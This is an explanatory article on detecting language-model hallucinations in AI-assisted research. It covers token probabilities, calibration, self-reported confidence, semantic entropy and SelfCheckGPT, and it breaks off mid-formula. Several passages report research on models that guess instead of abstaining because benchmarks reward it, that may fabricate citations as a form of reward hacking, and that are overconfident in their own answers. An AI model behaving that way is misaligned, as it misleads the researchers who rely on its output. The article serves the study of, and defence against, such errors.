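# Detecting and explaining language-model hallucinations in AI-assisted research

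## Hallucination, and how a detector is scored

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many scientists now use them to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft text. A hallucination in this work might be a sample size that appears in no trial report, or a fabricated reference, which is a citation to a work that does not exist. Hallucinations tend to read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them, so they are hard to spot by style. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are programs that score a piece of model output by how likely it is to be a hallucination.

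### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the step with a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where a model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The probability of a whole passage is the product of all such steps, with $w_i$ standing for the token at position $i$:

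$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Chatbots usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce "raise" on one run and "cut" on the next. Because each token affects the ones after it, a run that starts with "cut" will probably go on to give reasons for a cut. The probabilities reflect how similar sentences continued in the training text, which is often but not always a good guide to the facts. Nothing in this procedure checks the sentence against the Bank of Canada's actual decision.

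A language model turns its input into probabilities for the next token through many layers of calculation, several dozen in a large model. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the token's hidden state. Each layer updates these hidden states using those of earlier tokens, and the model computes the probabilities from the last token's hidden state at the final layer. A hidden state can therefore contain information that never appears in the text.

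### Kinds of hallucination

Authors classify hallucinations in overlapping ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the prompt or a supplied text. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, treats hallucination as separate from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence available to the model. A broader definition that also includes factuality errors is more useful to someone writing a paper, since either kind of error spoils the result.

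Gallium melts at about 29.8 °C, so a model that gives 39.8 °C has made a false statement about the world, as has a model that fabricates a reference.

Other errors can be found only by comparing the output with a source. In an example from the 2025 taxonomy, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the agency rejected it. The summary is not grounded, meaning that the supplied text does not support it. Research tasks leave plenty of room for such errors. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* counted invented study characteristics, fabricated quantitative values and findings attributed to a study that did not contain them. A grounded summary can still be wrong if the article itself is mistaken, and a correct fact that the model adds from its training is ungrounded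 because the supplied text does not support it.

Errors also differ in whether they recur when a model is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls output confabulation when it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. In the paper's example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions, sometimes names the KRAS G12C mutation, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. Invented references can also vary between attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a popular chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

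A model can instead repeat the same error consistently because it learned the error from its training data. If hundreds of web pages had copied a misprinted melting point for gallium, a model trained on them could answer 39.8 °C every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors, and systematic failures of reasoning, from their definition of confabulation, and they do not claim that their method detects them.

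### Why models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known account of why models produce a specific wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The team, mostly from OpenAI, first circulated the argument in a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The version in *Nature* traces the problem to two stages of a model's development.

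It begins with pretraining, in which developers fit the model's probabilities to a vast body of text. Errors arise there even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof turns a text generator into a classifier. Take a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of plausible false ones, and label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Now test this classifier on an equal mixture of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones, and write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for its error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The probability that the model generates a false statement, $\text{err}$, then satisfies

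$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small where there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a person's birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. When both terms are small, the rate at which the model generates falsehoods is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Both rates can be low for spelling because, unlike birthdays, it follows patterns.

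For arbitrary facts of that sort, Kalai and colleagues base the minimum hallucination rate on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relation in controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share. The theorem explains fabricated references less well, because most publications appear many times on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so it predicts few hallucinations about them. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database, which is plausible, but it does not test this explanation.

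Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and here the argument turns to scoring. Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong and give an abstention nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, which always beats zero. Of ten influential benchmarks that the team reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that was minimal. Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, makes the effect plain:

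| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary comparison, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher.

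The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when $p - L(1-p) > 0$, or $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is lower than they would have scored by refusing every question.

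Other tests of stated penalties are even less encouraging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering under high penalties, even when explicitly told to use their confidence when deciding. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models largely ignored penalties in the prompt, but training with a penalty for wrong answers did change how often they abstained. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews further mixed results, including training runs that left a model insensitive to the threshold in its prompt. Rewards during training can change behaviour, but it is harder to get one model to adjust to whatever stakes a user names.

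It is still unclear whether rewards also explain fabricated references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) concludes "possibly, but not proven". He found that post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant, raised the rate of fabricated citations in open models from 4.8% to 56.7%. He had predicted a larger increase on questions where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but did not find one, and instruction-following alone could explain the increase he did find.

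Penalties can help only as far as a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that it separates them well enough. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate whose confidence closely matched its accuracy. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. They infer that developers will often reject this tradeoff, and they would rather have models give uncertain answers with an honest hedge. They only conjecture that no model can avoid the tradeoff, but the SimpleQA figures give some support. Compared with forcing it to guess, letting GPT-5-mini abstain removed about 73% of its errors and 27% of its right answers, and 57% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

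Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) go further in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that the transformer architecture behind these models has no internal means of withholding an answer, so an abstention is just another learned pattern of words. That may be true, but GPT-5-mini abstained much more often on questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain.

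### Scoring a detector

A detector faces the same problem of separation. It gives each item a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to treat the item as suspect. Suppose a detector scores ten claims from a draft, the author sets the threshold at 0.5, and then checks all ten by hand:

| Claim | Score | Flagged | On checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of a cited article | 0.95 | yes | wrong |
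| Sample size of a trial | 0.85 | yes | wrong |
| Name of a gene variant | 0.80 | yes | correct |
| Effect size from a meta-analysis | 0.70 | yes | wrong |
| Year of a cited article | 0.55 | yes | correct |
| Dose used in a trial | 0.40 | no | correct |
| Melting point of gallium | 0.35 | no | wrong |
| Function of a protein | 0.25 | no | correct |
| Definition of a statistical test | 0.15 | no | correct |
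| Atomic number of carbon | 0.05 | no | correct |

Four of the ten claims are wrong, so the base rate, the share of items that are wrong, is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here three of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong items that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. Moving the threshold can raise one while lowering the other. At a threshold of 0.82, only the top two claims are flagged, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same detector would have lower precision on a draft with fewer errors.

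Most papers on detection report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated item higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four wrong and six correct claims above form 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct claim. The wrong claim has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

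The simulation by Yona and colleagues helps put that figure in context. Their simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71. With an AUROC of 0.85, cutting errors from 25% to 5% would still mean discarding about 28% of the correct answers, and keeping that loss below 5% would take an AUROC of at least 0.95. By their reading of the literature, published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

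Calibration is a different property: the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

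Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is their accuracy and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. A bin with mean confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure for exposing models that are confidently wrong. It does expose overconfidence on average, but it cannot identify which answers are wrong. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

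### Where a detector can look

A detector can compute its score from the model's output distribution, its hidden states or evidence outside the model. The choice depends largely on the user's access to the model. White-box access means the user can read the model's internal states, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Scientists using a commercial chatbot usually have only black-box access, which means they see just the text.

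Some services return token probabilities with the text. When a service does not, a user can still estimate the output distribution by asking the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which at the time exposed neither probabilities nor hidden states. They used the repeated answers to compute semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. This measure misses consistent errors, because most of the probability is then on the same wrong answer.

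Reading hidden states requires white-box access, so it suits a laboratory that runs its own model better than an outside user. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict hallucination from these states. A probe can learn to recognise consistent errors as well as confabulations if people have labelled enough examples and later questions resemble those in its training set.

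Outside evidence means a database, a retrieved paper or the source the model was summarising. Checking the model's text against this evidence requires no other information from the model. The check can catch a melting point that the model gets wrong on every run, unless the reference contains the same error.

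## Confidence from token probabilities and from the model's own report

A detector can estimate a model's confidence from the token probabilities computed during generation or by asking the model to assess its own answer. These signals are the easiest to obtain because they need no labelled examples or reference text.

### Token probability, perplexity and entropy

Suppose someone asks a model for gallium's melting point, as a number and unit only, and it answers "29.8 °C" in four tokens. With invented probabilities, the steps might look like this:

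| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.80 | 30 (0.15), 39 (0.05) | 0.61 |
| . | 0.98 | °C (0.02) | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 7 (0.20), 9 (0.10) | 0.80 |
| °C | 0.95 | degrees (0.05) | 0.20 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.52 for the whole answer. Software usually adds logarithms instead, because the product of hundreds of probabilities is too small to store accurately. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the sequence log-probability is

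$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. With natural logarithms it is −0.65 here. Extra tokens can only lower this sum, so it penalises long answers. Dividing by $T$ gives the length-normalised log-probability, −0.16. Perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

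The example has a perplexity of 1.18. A perplexity of 1 would mean every token had probability 1, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half.

Token entropy also takes in the candidates that the model did not pick. At position $t$, with vocabulary $V$, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In the table it peaks at the last digit, where 29.7 and 29.9 are still possible. Commercial services return at most the top few candidates at each step, so *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) puts all the remaining probability on a single "other" token, which makes the entropy slightly too low.

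Averaging over tokens can hide a low probability on an important token. Take a 20-token sentence in which 19 tokens have probability 0.99 and the crucial digit has only 0.2. Its perplexity is 1.09, which looks more confident than the four-token answer above. Scoring only the tokens that carry the fact avoids this problem but requires a way to identify them.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about the fact

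Without the instruction to give only a number and unit, the same model might write "29.8 °C" with probability 0.40, "It melts at 29.8 °C" with 0.35 and "About 29.8 °C" with 0.20. No single wording has a probability above 0.40, but the three together give the same temperature with probability 0.95. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the capital of France, which a model can give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

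*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool that colours each token by its probability, with red for anything below 0.2, so that people without technical training can see where a model is uncertain. However, a token can be red because a digit is doubtful or because six verbs would fit equally well, so the colour alone doesn't show whether a fact is in doubt.

A model can phrase the same answer to an open question in many ways, so measuring its confidence in that answer would require adding up the probabilities of every phrasing. Nobody can list them all, but sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning gives an estimate. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

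### Asking the model about its own answer

Another way to avoid the wording problem is to turn the answer into a true-or-false question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and the answer together and asked whether the answer was true. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gave to the single token "True", however long the original answer was.

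Their models were built at Anthropic and had up to 52 billion parameters, and most had only been through pretraining. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Showing a model several of its own attempts before asking it about one of them also helped. The team noticed that models tended to find their own answers more plausible, a bias that later work has measured.

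Verbalised confidence, unlike P(True), does not require token probabilities. The user asks the model how confident it is, and the model replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". This reply is generated text like any other, so it may partly imitate how people write about confidence. It also depends on the prompt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models whether passages were faithful to their sources, a form of hallucination detection. With an ordinary prompt, the models' calibration errors ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. With a longer prompt that included a warning about the model's past overconfidence and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding, the errors ranged from 3.3% to 13.5%. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning.

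The longer prompt changed the accuracy of the models' verdicts by less than three percentage points, up or down, so it mostly improved the confidence percentages rather than the verdicts.

### Calibration in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The set included spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

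$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 because it stated high confidence in many wrong answers.

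The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score alone does not show that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, so its percentages carried information about individual answers. Some of that advantage probably comes from the unknowable questions, which are easy to recognise, unlike a plausible but wrong sample size.

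### What later training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues explain why. Suppose that on each question in some class, a model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Shifting some probability away from it would improve the model's predictions of the training text, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. This explanation holds only if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before it writes the first word. In more than 650 evaluations, the team sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Pretrained models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

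Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, can undo good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the version that had also been through preference training. Kadavath and colleagues found similar damage in 2022 but repaired much of it by flattening all the probabilities by a common factor. This suggests that the probabilities still contained useful, though distorted, information about the model's accuracy.

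*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the overall effect of post-training on six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On a standard multiple-choice test, the expected calibration error of the answer probabilities rose from an average of 0.06 before post-training to 0.19 after, while accuracy rose 3.7 percentage points. Putting the question in chat format raised the error further, to 0.22.

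The same team then measured models' bias towards their own answers. They presented identical answers either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model to rate its confidence. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. A scientist who wants a chatbot to rate its confidence in a claim it made would therefore do better to paste the claim into a message as their own. This made the tested models less overconfident, though the effect may differ in larger commercial models.

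Training a model to reason can add to the overconfidence. The model works through mathematics or programming problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its final answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on competition mathematics. The model became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of the calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

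Their theoretical explanation is too strong. They argue that the best strategy under such a reward puts all the probability on a single correct response, but any mixture of correct responses would earn just as much. To explain the result, they need only the weaker claim that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to keep confidence in line with accuracy.

Changing the training reward can improve calibration. When Ma and colleagues tried two existing methods that mix calibration into the reward for correctness, calibration improved but accuracy fell. Their own method has the model write its confidence after the solution and rewards the two parts separately. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it cut calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reasoning training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained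 a model to state its confidence after reasoning, and most of the model's remaining errors then came with low confidence.

In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, although greater accuracy may account for some of that improvement. The high setting brought no further gain.

### Detecting errors, with and without misleading context

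Calibration aside, a detector has to rank wrong answers above right ones. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared several signals on three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are the ranges of AUROC across the three models:

| Questions | Mean log-probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77–0.81 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.64–0.76 | 0.64–0.78 |
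| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.55–0.60 | 0.53–0.60 |

Token probabilities and the model's own reported confidence are somewhat useful for trivia but close to chance on TruthfulQA, where a model may have learned the popular error from its training text. Probes trained on the models' hidden states did better in most of these comparisons. All these scores also depend on how accurately the test's answers are labeled right or wrong.

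The models answered those questions without any supporting passages. Scientists often supply a paper or let the model retrieve one, so Zhou and colleagues ran another experiment to see how a bad source affects the answers. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages from two datasets and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

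Correct passages made the answers more accurate and lowered the measured uncertainty. False passages made the models consistently wrong on many questions. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage but mostly got wrong with a false one, uncertainty stayed low in all three models, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. A useful warning signal would rise on these questions, because the false passage conflicts with what the model had learned.

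The measure behind this result is not an ordinary token probability. Zhou and colleagues computed it from the raw scores that a model assigns to its top $K$ candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. With $a_k$ as the score of candidate $k$, the uncertainty is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

so high scores mean low uncertainty. Adding the same amount to every score would lower this measure and leave the probabilities unchanged. The comparison also used only the least uncertain tokens in each answer. It therefore does not show how much a detector based on log-probability would lose. Still, their opening example points the same way for probabilities. Asked who the US president is, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" without context, and the top next-token score was 30.6, against 25.9 for the runner-up. Given the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the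 2024 election, it adopted the invented name, with a top score of 45.3 against 32.0. Among the listed candidates, that takes the top token from about 98% to practically 100%.

A token's probability depends on everything in the prompt. When a passage in the prompt states an answer plainly, a high probability may only mean that the model has copied it. Low uncertainty about a claim drawn from a supplied paper is therefore not evidence that the paper is right.

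### Which models return token probabilities

Access to these signals has narrowed. Google officially introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced, and withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro that November. When a developer asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, tells them to leave the log-probability settings out of requests. Hsiao's survey covers the older models and Claude, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek and a hosted version of Kimi among the services that still offer token probabilities:

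| Model | Token probabilities | Candidates per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | up to 20 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | in some configurations | up to 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | no | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | no | – |
| Claude, all models | no | – |
| DeepSeek | yes, but perhaps not for reasoning models | up to 20 |
| Kimi, through Cloudflare | yes | up to 20 |

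Many hosts of open-weight models do not return log-probabilities either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded, or 23%.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can compute the full probability distribution over tokens at every step. Pesaranghader and Li mention using such a model to score text from a closed one, but this measures the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. For the newest GPT models and for Claude, the remaining options are to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or to ask it the same question several times.

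## Disagreement among repeated answers: semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended and tested it in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Software first samples about ten answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They sampled one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, which favours the model's most likely tokens, and treated it as the model's actual answer for grading.

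The software then groups the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a group if each entails the other. A model asked for the target of sotorasib might answer "KRAS G12C" or "It inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS". These answers entail each other in the context of the question, so they share a group. "It inhibits KRAS" follows from both but doesn't entail either, so it forms a separate group.

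A second language model judges entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for single-sentence answers and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on entailment, for claims from longer texts. To save work, the software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups. Let $P(s \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $s$ to question $x$. Adding up the probabilities in each group $c$ and dividing by the total gives

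$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{s \in c'} P(s \mid x)}$$

and the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

The division is needed because ten samples do not cover every possible answer. The team used length-normalised probabilities, though they found little theoretical justification for this in earlier work.

Without token probabilities, the software can simply count. Discrete semantic entropy replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $n_c/M$, the share of the $M$ answers that fall in group $c$, and it performed about as well in the team's tests. Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question divide like this:

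| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Something else | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The total is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It reaches its maximum, 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning. It is zero when all ten are identical, even if they all name G12D.

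The score applies to the question rather than to any single answer. It is 0.90 whether the reply on the user's screen names G12C or G12D. A user who rejected every reply with a score above 0.5 would therefore reject the right answer to this question six times in ten.

In one of the paper's examples, the method worked on a scientific question. A Llama 2 model described STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids, as a regulator of the mTOR pathway. Further samples linked it to the actin cytoskeleton, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism, so the semantic entropy was high. In another example, the software grouped the answers wrongly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. Both answers were right, but the software put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Two roundings of the same effect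 size could cause a similar false alarm.

### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of five question sets and six models. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, Google searches, life sciences and primary-school mathematics, and the models answered them without supporting passages. These are the average AUROCs:

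| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Naive entropy differs from semantic entropy mainly in skipping the grouping step, so grouping accounts for most of the 0.10 gap between them. Semantic entropy also performed similarly across model families and sizes, averaging 0.78 to 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve in larger models, and the team thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

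The classifier can also learn to catch consistent errors, so the team took its low score as a sign that confabulations were a main type of error. This inference is weak because the classifier was a simple logistic regression trained on only 400 questions per dataset, which may be enough to explain the low score. The language models also date from 2023, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

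### Longer passages

A paragraph makes many claims, and a model that writes it again may make different ones. One version of a biography might describe the person's family and another their career, but this difference doesn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions.

In their test, GPT-4 wrote a biography and then listed its factual claims. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and it answered each question three more times given the preceding text, producing 18 new answers per claim. For each question, the software computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the entropy over the six questions.

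The biographies described 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The team checked all 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy separated false claims from true ones better than an adapted P(True), and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when the team rejected more than 20% of the claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The test had too few false claims to settle such a small difference. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, which sometimes missed an obvious aspect of a claim.

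SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, handles long text more simply. It samples several complete responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the main response against them. In the best-known variant, a language model reads one sampled response at a time and answers whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, a sentence that gets two "yes" answers and three "no" answers scores 0.6. Variants that need less computation compare word frequencies or sentence similarity instead.

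Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, compared SelfCheckGPT with their own variants on two datasets. One contains 1,908 sentences from biographies by GPT-3.5. The other contains GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, once for finding errors and once for finding correct content. Unlike the AUROC, this measure depends on the base rate, because a random ranking scores whatever share of the items belongs to the target class. The table adds that random score, calculated from the datasets' labels:

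| Method | Biographies, errors | Biographies, correct | Mathematics, errors | Mathematics, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 70 | about 30 | 86 | 14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word frequencies | 86 | 58 | 86 | 15 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted GPT-3.5 | 93 | 67 | 96 | 57 |
| Same approach, prompted GPT-4o | 94 | 74 | 94 | 24 |

Muhammed and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the methods catch wrong mathematics well. Since 86% of the solutions were wrong, the word-frequency method's score of 86 on mathematical errors is no better than chance, and only the prompted versions were informative there. The researchers also conclude that the methods struggle to recognise correct solutions, and GPT-4o's score for this fell from 74 on biographies to 24 on mathematics.

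Mathematics is hard for any method that compares samples, because two solutions can share nearly every step and end in different numbers, or reach the same number by different steps. Comparing whole solutions can therefore make conflicting answers appear to agree.

### Fewer samples and softer groups

Sampling ten answers multiplies the compute needed for each question, and grouping them adds more. If all ten answers differ, the software compares 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 entailment judgments. A probe can avoid the resampling by predicting semantic entropy from hidden states, which requires white-box access. Other researchers have tried to extract more information from each sample.

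Simple counting works badly with few samples. With two answers, it can return only 0 if they match or 0.69 if they differ. Two matching answers are weak evidence of consistency, yet they get the same zero as ten matching answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, fix this with a Bayesian estimate. They start from a prior belief about how the model spreads its probability over $K$ possible meanings, then update it with each answer. In the simplest version, where $c_j$ of the $N$ answers have meaning $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior, the expected entropy is

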